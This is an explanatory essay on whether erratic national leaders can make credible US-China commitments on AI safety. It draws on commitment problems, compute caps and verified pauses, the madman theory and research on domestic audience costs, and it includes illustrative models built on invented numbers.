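# Can volatile national leaders make credible commitments on AI safety?

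## What makes a promise between governments credible?

In international relations, a credible commitment is a promise or threat that others expect its maker to carry out. Governments depend on such commitments when they limit weapons, open markets or settle borders, and they have begun to exchange promises about artificial intelligence (AI).

The United States and China matter most here because their companies build the strongest AI systems. Both governments have reasons to want a promise on AI safety and reasons to break one. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) compares them with the Cold War superpowers, which remained adversaries but shared an interest in preventing an accidental nuclear launch. Neither government gains if an advanced system acts in ways its makers did not intend. But many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software,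 also have military value, and Werbach doubts that either government will give them up.

A volatile, or erratic, leader is one whose decisions are hard to predict from interests, stated policy or past conduct. The term describes behaviour and reputation, not a medical condition. Critics have applied it to leaders of several countries, including Nikita Khrushchev, Richard Nixon, Muammar Gaddafi, Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump. But other governments have to decide whether to believe even the steadiest leader's promises, because nobody can force a state to keep them.

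### Promises without an enforcer

A company that breaks a contract can expect a lawsuit, and bailiffs and police can enforce the court's judgment. States can take disputes to the International Court of Justice in The Hague, but only if all the parties consent. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counts seventy-four states that have given general consent in advance, which covers only disputes with other states that have done the same. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can appeal to the United Nations Security Council, but the Council has never used its power to enforce one. The United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto enforcement.

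States obey the court more often than this description suggests. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Colter Paulson, which found that states appeared to comply fully with 80 percent of decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 percent from then until 2004. Compliance with interim orders, issued during a case, has been around half and has fallen as the court has taken on more high-stakes disputes. An AI race between great powers would be among the hardest cases for compliance.

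*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010), a review of the political science, describes a dominant view that an agreement no third party can enforce has to be self-enforcing. On this view, each party keeps the agreement because it gains more from continuing than from breaking it off, and the penalty for a breach is the loss of those future gains.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) examines the same gap from the promiser's side. Law textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A firm that could not be sued would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, so its liability gives it the power to make a promise. Governments mostly lack that power and have to find a substitute. They can make it in their interest to keep the promise, attach a penalty to breaking it, or make themselves unable to break it.

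### The commitment problem and the information problem

A commitment problem is the difficulty of striking a deal when one side may later gain by breaking it and nothing stops it from doing so. The idea is prominent in political science largely because it helps explain why states go to war. Fighting harms both sides, so some settlement should exist that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that states can fail to reach such a settlement because one of them would have an incentive to break it and no authority exists to enforce it. A government may promise in good faith today but face quite different incentives next year, and its partner knows this when they sign.

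Suppose two states, A and B, lead the world in AI and would both be safer if development slowed. Each gets a yearly score, using invented numbers. If both race, each scores 1. If both hold back, each scores 3. If one races while the other holds back, the racer scores 4 and the other scores 0. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but in any single year each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Each fears that the other would later break an agreement to hold back, so neither signs one, and both end up with 1.

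Repetition can change A's best choice. Suppose B would respond to any cheating by racing in every later year. A then chooses between getting 3 every year and getting 4 once, followed by 1 every year after. Let *d* be the weight A gives to each year relative to the year before, so that a *d* of 0.9 means next year counts nine-tenths as much as this one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). A does at least as well by keeping it if *d* is at least one third, which is not a demanding condition.

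However, the calculation assumes B can still retaliate. If one year of cheating gave A a lead that B could never close, A would collect 4 every year, and no value of *d* would sustain the agreement. Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a much fuller model of a leading and a following AI power. Both countries gain from a joint pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

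The information problem is separate: one side doesn't know whether the other is complying today. If B could see into every data centre in A, it would know that A was keeping the agreement now, but not whether A would still keep it next spring. Conversely, a state with every reason to comply for decades can look guilty to a partner that can't see inside. Fearon made a related distinction between commitment problems and private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength and resolve and has reasons to misrepresent. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his distinction to a race for superintelligence. It treats both as raising the risk of a pre-emptive war and puts more weight on commitment problems.

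Inspections address the information problem directly, but they help with the commitment problem only indirectly, by allowing other states to respond quickly to a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state that detects a breach of an AI agreement can abandon the agreement at once, so the defector has less chance of building a large lead and less to gain from trying.

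### Four sources of credibility

Simmons distinguishes the burdens a government bears before a promise takes effect from the penalties it faces only after a breach. A hard fight to ratify a treaty is evidence that the government is serious at the time, because one that planned to cheat would be unlikely to go through it. The promise will constrain the government later only if breaking it brings a penalty or is impossible. Political scientists usually look for such penalties and barriers in four places.

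A leader who backs out of a public promise may be punished at home by losing votes, support in the legislature or standing in the ruling party. Researchers call this an audience cost. Survey experiments lend the idea some support, though Simmons warns that survey answers do not translate easily into electoral pressure.

Reputation abroad helps make promises credible because a state that breaks one agreement may find fewer partners for the next. The effect is uneven because governments cultivate several reputations at once. On trade, for example, a government may want to seem cooperative to foreigners and responsive to its own constituents.

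The partner can also retaliate, as B does in the example above. Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) adds that this works only if retaliating in kind hurts the party with the motive to cheat. This is often true in trade and in the conduct of war, but rarely in human rights, where a government that mistreats its own citizens loses little if another does the same.

Finally, a state may be physically or legally unable to break its word. Schelling imagined two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and destroy its usefulness to make sure of it. Legal barriers tend to be weaker, because a treaty can contain an exit clause that sets the terms on which a party may leave. Under START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests (*International Agreements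 to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Training and compute

The promises governments can usefully make about AI depend on how developers build it. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which are set through training. Computers run the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measure how far its output misses the target, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. Compute is the processing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Gan divides its uses into serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. All three draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that uses more compute for one has less for the others.

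Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A run of 10^22 FLOP would occupy sixteen H100 data-centre chips, made by the American company Nvidia, for about a week, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger, but still only a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

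The draft treaty's commentary attributes recent progress in AI mainly to growth in training compute, which is one reason to regulate it. Another is that inspectors can count chips. Schelling wrote that when the parties to a bargain cannot observe what they care about, they may have to write the bargain in terms of something they can observe. Here they care about how dangerous a model is. The commentary concedes that a limit on capabilities would be preferable, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a training compute threshold as a proxy, because the science of AI safety is too immature to support a better test. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. A state could then comply with the threshold and still build what the agreement was meant to prevent.

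### A ladder of AI commitments

Promises on AI safety could range from a sentence in a communiqué to the suspension of a major industry's research. Schelling thought small promises were useful because two parties that do not trust each other on a large issue can practise on minor bargains first.

A shared declaration is the weakest kind of promise. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A foreign government could hardly tell if the other side broke this agreement by letting a machine launch an attack with no human taking part in the decision. The terms are also loose, since Bessent referred first to any military decision and then to major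 military actions.

An incident channel goes further because it requires governments to act. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up so that each could alert the other to a serious AI incident. A government would break the promise by staying silent, reporting late or sending a false account. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would have to give. Until the two governments settle these terms, either could justify its silence by claiming that an incident was not serious enough to report.

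Under an agreement to share testing methods, each side would show the other how it checks advanced models for dangerous abilities before release. Bessent expected such an exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), although Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Either side would break the promise by holding back its best methods or handing over obsolete ones. If the promise also covered using the tests, skipping them at home would break it too. Exchanging methods would not by itself require anyone to withhold a model that failed.

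A cap on compute gives the promise a numerical limit. The 2025 draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The lower the cap has to be, the more actors have enough chips to exceed it, and Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". A state could break the cap openly, by using undeclared chips, or by disguising one large run as several small ones. Unlike silence on a hotline, exceeding the cap is a clear violation, provided that someone can get the evidence to establish it.

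The strongest commitment is a verified pause, in which both sides stop training more capable models for a period and each can check that the other has stopped. (A compute pause is an agreed halt or cap on the computing power used to train more capable models.) Gan's example is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. A state could break the pause by training in secret elsewhere or by shutting the inspectors out. It could also announce that it was leaving and resume training. If the treaty had an exit clause like START's, a leader who gave the required notice could do this without breaking any promise, but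 the partner would still face a rival training at full speed.

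## How does an erratic leader weaken a promise?

A government that signs an AI agreement has to guess how likely the other side's leader is to break it or withdraw, and an erratic leader makes the guess harder. People call leaders erratic for at least four reasons. Some leaders act on impulse, some consistently pursue unusual goals, and some hide their intentions as a bargaining tactic. Sometimes each leader is steady, but the country's policy changes sharply whenever a new one takes office. These weaken a promise to different degrees, and unusual goals may not weaken it.

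### Four kinds of volatility

The distinction between impulse and unusual wants goes back to "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture that the early nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. He wanted to explain how a "blackmailer" could make a threat of war believable when war would do great harm to both sides. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) quotes his two answers.

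One of Ellsberg's answers was unpredictability. The victim comes to believe that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything", and that may be enough to make the victim give in. If the victim would lose 1,000 in a war and 5 by giving in (invented numbers), a 1 percent chance of war is an expected loss of 10, twice the loss from giving in. Ellsberg's other answer was "deviation from 'normal' payoffs". Such a blackmailer calculates well and behaves consistently, but puts abnormal values on the outcomes, for example by not minding the losses from war or by refusing anything less than total victory. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice to American policymakers.

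Both traits can make a threat more believable, but they affect a promise differently. A blackmailer who might do anything might also attack a victim who has paid. McManus argues that if a leader may attack at any moment on a change of mood, an opponent's safety depends less on its own actions, so it has less reason to comply. In an AI agreement, a government that stayed under a compute cap could still see the deal collapse overnight. Impulsiveness does less harm when only provocation triggers it. McManus places Nikita Khrushchev, during the Berlin crisis, among leaders whose opponents expected outbursts only after provocation, and Muammar Gaddafi among those whose opponents expected them at any time. A partner can try not to provoke a leader with a known temper, though this is hard when the two governments also quarrel over trade and technology.

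Unusual preferences need not weaken a promise if they are stable. A leader who feared an AI accident far more than other politicians did, or who cared unusually strongly about agreements he had signed himself, might keep a promise more faithfully than a conventional successor would. The partner only has to learn what the leader wants and design the agreement around it.

However, the partner can misread what the leader wants. In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Adolf Hitler "half mad", but after meeting him told the cabinet he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that key British officials gave way over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, partly because they believed or hoped that Hitler's extreme demands were limited to uniting Germans. Six months later Hitler occupied Prague. McManus expects opponents to resist early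 if they think a leader will always want more, since each concession would leave them weaker when the next demand came.

Deliberate unpredictability is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what the leader keeps secret. Donald Trump told The New York Times in 2016 that "we need unpredictability" and that he did not want others to know what he was thinking. John Foster Dulles, a more conventional politician, took a similar view as US secretary of state in 1954, when he proposed not telling the enemy in advance when, where or how the United States would respond to aggression. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), accepts that a government may keep an enemy guessing to make him anxious or to leave his defences less prepared. But a government that wants the enemy to know what behaviour will satisfy it has to find a believable way to tell him.

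This suggests that an AI agreement could still work if a government were vague about how it would punish cheating, as long as it was entirely clear about what it would do if the other side complied. Vagueness about the response to compliance would weaken the promise. That may be difficult to avoid, since a leader who boasts that nobody can read his intentions gives his partners little reason to think one document is an exception.

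When policy swings, a promise can be reliable until the leader who made it leaves office. After defeating Austria and France, Otto von Bismarck built a reputation for restraint by declining to annex Austrian territory and by tying Germany into a series of treaties. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), this reputation delayed an alliance between France and Russia for several decades, but his successors undermined it. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, and then dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against him, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably going back on its word.

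How much a leader's swings damage trust depends partly on whether foreigners attach a reputation to the leader or to the state. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that reputations attach more to leaders who have outsized influence over the policy in question. They give Trump's reputation for volatility as an example of a leader's, and the United States' refusal to negotiate with groups that take its citizens hostage as an example of a state's. AI policy is new and has few established practices for a successor to inherit, so promises about it probably depend more on the individual leader than promises about hostages do.

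### Why threats can gain while assurances lose

Schelling pointed out that a threat must also carry a promise. "One more step and I shoot" stops someone only if it implies "And if you stop I won't," because otherwise the person gains nothing by stopping. Schelling would sometimes warn a child, vaguely, that bad behaviour would make him angry, and another child would remark that "Daddy's mad already," which ruined the warning's effect.

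An assurance is a promise not to harm or exploit the other side if it complies. Some assurances become easier to believe over time. If a border guard has orders to shoot intruders, everyone who stays back unharmed confirms that staying back is safe. Assurances are harder to believe when a government demands that the other side change course, because nothing yet shows that the demands will stop there. Schelling thought only a long record of keeping such assurances could show this in advance. He added that when compliance takes time, as when one side must stop an activity and not resume it, the bargain needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat that its maker can repeat. A compute pause closely resembles this kind of bargain.

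The assurance can fail because a state expects to lose too little from war. McManus summarises a formal model that she and Andrew Kydd published in 2017, in which a state can attack even after the other side has met its demand. If that state expects to lose less from war, a peaceful settlement can be harder to reach, because the target fears another conflict and hesitates to make concessions that would weaken it.

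In a simplified example with invented numbers, State A holds 40 percent of a disputed territory and demands another 20 percent. If A fights, it has a 70 percent chance of taking the whole territory, so war is worth 70 percent of the territory to A, minus its losses from the fighting.

- If war costs A 40, fighting is worth 30. A already has 40, so its threat is empty.
- If war costs A 20, fighting is worth 50. A would fight rather than stay at 40, but would keep the peace once it had 60. Both the threat and the assurance are believable.
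- If war costs A only 5, fighting is worth 65. A would fight at 40, and it would still fight at 60. The threat is believable and the assurance is not.

The target could offer 65 instead. But if the extra land also improved A's chances in the next war, A's price would rise again. A leader who seems not to mind war looks like the version of A whose costs are 5. This is the logic behind the summary that McManus, in *Crazy Like a Fox*, gave in a 2025 talk: perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to commit to peace, especially when the leader's reputation for madness is very strong. (Tests of such reputations against past disputes and in surveys are a separate matter.)

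Strength can have a similar double effect even when no one suspects madness. Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Separately, some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

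On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority raised respondents' belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered their belief in its assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. The effects are modest, the respondents were members of the public rather than officials, and the experiment did not vary how erratic China's leader was. But the results suggest that a government can make its assurances more believable without making its threats less believable. An impulsive leader will find that difficult, because building a record of restraint requires consistent behaviour over time.

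Most of the promises governments would make each other on AI are assurances: not to exceed the cap while the other stays below it, not to train in secret during a pause, and not to exploit an accident that the other has honestly reported. An agreement also needs a threat, usually to resume racing if the other side cheats. Neither government has to seem mad for the other to believe that threat, because both are already tempted to race. A reputation for madness therefore strengthens a threat that is already credible, while weakening assurances that are already hard to believe.

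Unpredictability might still help earlier, by frightening a reluctant rival into negotiations. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. The first two can support a promise just as well as a threat. The last two are of little use once the rival is negotiating and wants to know whether it can safely slow its laboratories down.

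### A simple model of breach

A small calculation shows how much volatility alone can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real leader.

Suppose a leader has agreed to a compute cap. Each quarter, the leader feels some temptation to break it, perhaps because a rival has made progress or because of an unrelated quarrel. Breaking it also brings a penalty, such as lost trade or retaliation. The leader breaks the promise in any quarter when the temptation exceeds the penalty.

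Suppose temptation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most values fall near the average and extreme ones are rare. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the values spread, and is larger for a more volatile leader. Let *m* be the amount by which the loss from a breach exceeds average temptation. The chance of breach in one quarter is then *p* = 1 − Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The chance of at least one breach in *n* quarters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A four-year US presidential term has sixteen quarters.

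| Leader | Margin (*m*) | Spread (σ) | Breach in one quarter | Breach within a year | Breach within 16 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 9% | 31% |
| Volatile | 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 50% | 94% |
| Volatile, with the cost raised by 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.13% | 0.5% | 2% |

The steady and volatile leaders in the first two rows have the same average temptation to break a promise and face the same penalty for doing so. An intelligence service that correctly judged their average intentions would find no difference between them, yet the steady leader's promise will probably last four years and the volatile leader's almost certainly won't. Volatility is much less of a threat to a promise of a few months. The volatile leader has an 84 percent chance of keeping a promise through any single quarter, but only a 6 percent chance of keeping it through all sixteen.

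The last row shows that a higher cost of exit can offset volatility. Reliability depends on the ratio of margin to spread, so a leader who is twice as volatile needs twice the margin to be equally reliable. Raising the cost by 2 would make the volatile leader as reliable as the steady one, and raising it by 4 makes the volatile leader much more reliable.

Volatility can also make a leader who is expected to defect more likely to comply. If average temptation exceeds the cost by 2, the leader complies in only 2.3 percent of quarters when σ is 1, but in 15.9 percent when σ is 2. An erratic hawk may therefore agree to something that a consistent hawk would always refuse. The chance that the erratic one then complies for sixteen quarters in a row is less than one in a trillion, so such a leader's cooperative moments are useful mainly for steps that are hard to reverse.

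The 94 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that quarters are independent, meaning that temptation in one quarter does not help predict temptation in the next. That assumption fits a leader whose moods pass quickly. If a leader's temptation were instead set once at the start of the term, the chance of breach over the whole term would be 15.9 percent, the same as for one quarter. This is closer to the case of a leader with stable but unusual preferences, which the partner is unsure of at first but can learn. Real leaders presumably fall somewhere in between. A change of leader, by contrast, can shift the average temptation. If a successor's average were 4 units higher than the steady leader's, the chance of breach in a quarter would rise from 2.3 to 97.7 percent, even if the successor were just as even-tempered.

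The penalty for breach is also fixed in the model, but a real leader may be able to lower it by replacing officials who object or by persuading supporters that the other side cheated first. The partner's response would change the penalty too, which is a subject for the study of repeated dealings. Under the bell curve, extreme temptations are very rare. If they are more common in politics, the 2 percent in the last row is too low.

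Finally, the model assumes that the leader responds to costs. Schelling recalled that British and American diplomats in the early 1950s tried to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, that his dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could damage his country. They were apparently unsure whether he understood them. Schelling concluded that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot understand it or "cannot control himself". A higher penalty for leaving an AI agreement would not restrain such a leader, so the partner would need an arrangement that the leader could not undo alone.

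## Do leaders pay at home for breaking promises abroad?

A partner that cannot rely on a leader's self-control can look for other people who would punish the leader for breaking a promise, most obviously the leader's own voters and colleagues. Their displeasure would add to the penalty in the model above, and a foreign government that could foresee it would have a reason to believe the promise. Political scientists developed this idea to explain threats of war, and most of the evidence still concerns threats, although an AI agreement would consist mainly of promises of restraint.

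### How an audience makes words costly

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a political war of attrition between two leaders. At each moment a leader can attack, escalate or back down. Backing down brings an audience cost, a political penalty at home that rises as the public confrontation goes on. A president who has spent three weeks demanding that an invader withdraw will therefore find it harder to back down than one who never mentioned the invasion.

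Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting is worth −3 to a leader and giving way quietly is worth 0. The leader would rather give way, and the adversary knows it. Now the leader threatens war on television, and people at home would punish a retreat enough to lower its value to −5. The leader would now rather fight, and an adversary that understands the leader's position at home should believe the threat. A second leader, for whom fighting is worth −10, would still retreat after making the same threat and end up with −5. That leader has more reason to avoid making the threat at all, so a leader's willingness to make it is also some evidence that the leader would fight. But if both sides commit themselves publicly before either has learned enough about the other, they can end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

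Audience costs apply to promises as well as threats, but the concept is narrower than it may sound. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, stress that Fearon separated the penalty for conceding an issue, which is the same whenever a leader concedes, from the extra penalty for having taken a public stand first. Only the extra penalty is an audience cost. If voters are angry that a president let dangerous AI training resume, their anger counts as an audience cost only to the extent that the earlier promise increased it.

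### Voters, politburos and personal rulers

Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage in crises. Voters can safely remove a president at the next election, while an official who moves against a dictator risks prison or death. On this reasoning, democratic leaders should make fewer empty threats and win more of the crises they enter, because their opponents know that a leader who retreats could lose office.

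In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that many autocrats also have an audience, though a small one. She set three conditions for an audience cost. Some group at home must have the means and incentive to act together against the leader. Its members must think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made the threat. Foreigners must also be able to see that the group could act.

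Autocracies most often fail the first condition. An official who wants to remove the leader is safe only if enough others join in, and a leader who controls the secret police can find out who has been talking. Officials who owe their careers to the leader may prefer to keep even a bad one. Nikita Khrushchev had neither protection. He did not control the KGB, the Soviet security service, and the men who removed him in 1964 secured its cooperation beforehand. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts after he fell. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged seventeen of his twenty-six Politburo members and put relatives in high office. Critics called Khrushchev erratic, so his removal shows that a volatile leader can still have colleagues capable of punishing him.

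Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or use of force resisted with military action of its own, which should happen less often when targets believe the challenger. After allowing for relative power, alliances and other differences, she estimated the chance of resistance at about 27 percent when the challenger was a stable democracy, and about the same when it was a single-party state. The chance was 48 percent for "personalist" regimes, in which one person controls appointments and the security services, and 44 percent for new democracies, whose rules were still untested.

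Weeks's categories depend on who controls careers and police, and by that test China has moved towards personal rule, though it is formally a single-party state with a Central Committee and a Politburo like the Soviet party's. Its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the top leadership largely with allies. He also chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, and his anti-corruption campaign has removed many senior officials, including two former defence ministers. A Politburo member who thought Xi had damaged China by breaking an AI agreement would have few safe ways to find out which colleagues shared that view.

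Even if such a group existed, foreigners would struggle to see it. Western newspapers reported on Khrushchev's insecurity before and after the Cuban missile crisis, but outsiders know much less about disagreement around Xi. A group that foreigners can't see might restrain him without making his promise more believable in Washington. The people closest to Chinese policy also might not object to a breach. Officers and officials who want China to lead in AI might think worse of Xi for signing a cap than for breaking it.

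### What researchers found when they looked

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested public reaction directly in a survey experiment with more than a thousand American adults. Everyone read about one country invading another. In one version, the president stayed out from the beginning. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. In both versions the invasion succeeded and American troops stayed home, so any difference in opinion had to come from the threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Many of those who disapproved said the president had damaged the country's credibility.

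An effect of 16 points would matter in an election, but it may combine two kinds of disapproval. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued that some people object to the president's inconsistency and others to his having threatened force at all (a "belligerence cost"). Their experiment added a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that average approval is 60 percent for a president who says nothing and stays out, 52 for one who threatens and fights, and 44 for one who threatens and retreats. The drop from 60 to 44 looks like a 16-point penalty for breaking his word, but the president who kept his word also lost 8 points. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions the evidence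 that voters punish empty threats out of concern for the nation's reputation.

A promise to respect a compute cap is not belligerent, so the public could punish a leader who broke it only for being inconsistent. People's views of the new policy could add to that penalty or offset it.

Survey answers also provide little evidence about whether foreign governments notice any of this. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the statistical studies that had found a democratic advantage. They showed that the standard lists of disputes contain few successful threats by democracies and many cases in which nobody made a threat. Using a list of 210 demands backed by threats of force between 1918 and 2001, they found that targets gave in to democracies no more often than to other states. Their criticism also applies to Weeks's figures, because she used one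 of the standard lists and because a target that does not fight back has not necessarily done what the challenger wanted.

Snyder and Borghard examined crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any signs that leaders feared or suffered audience costs. Leaders usually kept their threats vague to preserve their options. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency, and Snyder and Borghard found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had already wanted a hard line and had often pressed for the threat.

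They also describe how leaders avoid carrying out definite threats. A leader can claim that the opponent's action was not of the kind the threat covered, that concessions elsewhere have removed the need to act, or that some minor measure has fulfilled the threat. A government that exceeded a compute cap could make any of these excuses, for example by saying that the training run served safety research or that the cap applied only to a different kind of model. The loosely worded understanding between Trump and Xi on AI in military decisions would be even easier to evade.

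Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share some of these doubts about the theory but do not think historical cases can settle the matter. A leader who makes a speech to make it harder to back down is unlikely to write down that motive, because the public might resent being used. The lack of such a document in the archive therefore proves little. Historical cases also have a selection problem, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz raised in 2001. If leaders avoid threats they would be punished at home for abandoning, the record will rarely show the punishments that restrain them most. It would also omit AI promises that a government declined to make because it expected to break them.

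Gartzke and Lupu think the theory may be weakest in what it assumes the public knows. It requires people to hear about both the commitment and the retreat, but most follow foreign policy loosely. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates audience costs country by country, found that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders matter in addition to whether a country is a democracy. Troop movements are hard to hide from journalists, but a training run in a guarded data centre is much easier to hide, and voters cannot punish a breach they never hear about. An inspection system would help even if the other government learned nothing new from its reports, because domestic critics could cite them.

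### Do voters punish broken promises of restraint?

A president can go back on his word by backing down from a threat ("backing out") or by entering a conflict he promised to stay out of ("backing in"). In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) reasoned that a public that values consistency should punish both. Respondents in their survey experiment did, but they punished backing out more.

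A government that exceeded an AI limit would be backing in, or doing something it had promised not to do. The result therefore suggests that breaking an AI pledge would bring a real audience cost, but a smaller one than abandoning a threat of war. More encouragingly for promises of restraint, when the president said that new information had changed his mind, this reduced the penalty less for breaking a promise to stay out than for abandoning a threat. Levy and colleagues think this partly explains why the two penalties differ. But people may demand a better reason for joining a war, which puts soldiers' lives at risk, than for letting some companies train larger models.

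*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) comes closer to the kind of agreement at issue, because it studies a breach of an international trade agreement. Chaudoin asked Americans about a leader who restricted trade, and told some of them that the restriction would break an agreement. People who had no strong opinion about trade thought worse of the leader for the breach. The breach made little difference to people with strong opinions either way, who mostly judged the policy. This counts against the theory, because people with strong opinions are the most likely to write to a legislator, give money or change their vote.

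*Trade Rage* found a similar result for trade threats. Its survey experiments described an American president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. He either left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or threatened to raise them and followed through. The United States and China had been in a trade war for just over a year at the time, so respondents had good reason to know what tariffs cost. They rated the president lower for making the threat but generally supported backing down. If audiences mainly punished inconsistency, they should have preferred a president who carried out the threat.

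For AI, this implies that which policy voters favor matters more than whether a president has signed an agreement. If most voters think that racing is dangerous, a president who resumes it will lose support whether or not he promised to hold back. If they come to think that restraint is helping China, breaking the promise may be popular. A foreign government might not care whether a president keeps the agreement this year because voters oppose racing or because they dislike broken promises. Over ten years it would care a great deal, because one frightening demonstration by a rival can change voters' minds about racing, and a president held back only by their opposition to it could then break the promise without losing support.

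Leaders can also influence how the public reacts to a broken promise. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that a president who explains a retreat by citing new information faces a much smaller audience cost, the domestic penalty for backing down. Other politicians' reactions also matter, so a president has reason to line up supporters in Congress before reversing. Gooch (2022) notes more generally in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire* that politicians can offset the penalty for changing position by justifying the change persuasively.

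Few subjects produce as much new information as AI. New models appear every few months, and their abilities often surprise the companies that built them. A president who wanted to abandon a limit on AI could say that intelligence agencies had found a secret Chinese project, or that a new kind of model had made the limit pointless. Most voters could not check either claim, and part of the evidence would be classified. Some of these excuses would be true, so a good agreement has to allow for new facts, but an insincere leader could use any clause that does so to justify breaking it.

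A leader's most useful excuse for breaking an agreement may be that the other side cheated first. Schweinberger, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with 4,181 participants in the United States and China. She found that accusing the other country of breaking its trade promises has important effects on how people in both countries regard trade cooperation between them. Her subject was tariffs, but an American president or a Chinese leader who wanted to leave an AI agreement could use the same rhetoric, and audiences in both countries are used to hearing it.

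### Leaders known for reversals

Audience costs may be smaller for a leader whom voters already consider unreliable. If voters punish a reversal because of what they learn from it about the leader, they will punish it less when they learn little. Suppose a reliable leader breaks one promise in five and an unreliable leader breaks four in five. Voters who had thought there was a 20 percent chance that their leader was unreliable would raise it to 50 percent after one broken promise. Voters who had already put the chance at 90 percent would raise it only to about 97 percent.

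Party loyalty could shield such a leader further. Supporters who admire him may accept any explanation he offers, and opponents already disapprove of him and would vote against him anyway. If this argument is right, a volatile and polarising president would face almost no audience cost for breaking a public promise.

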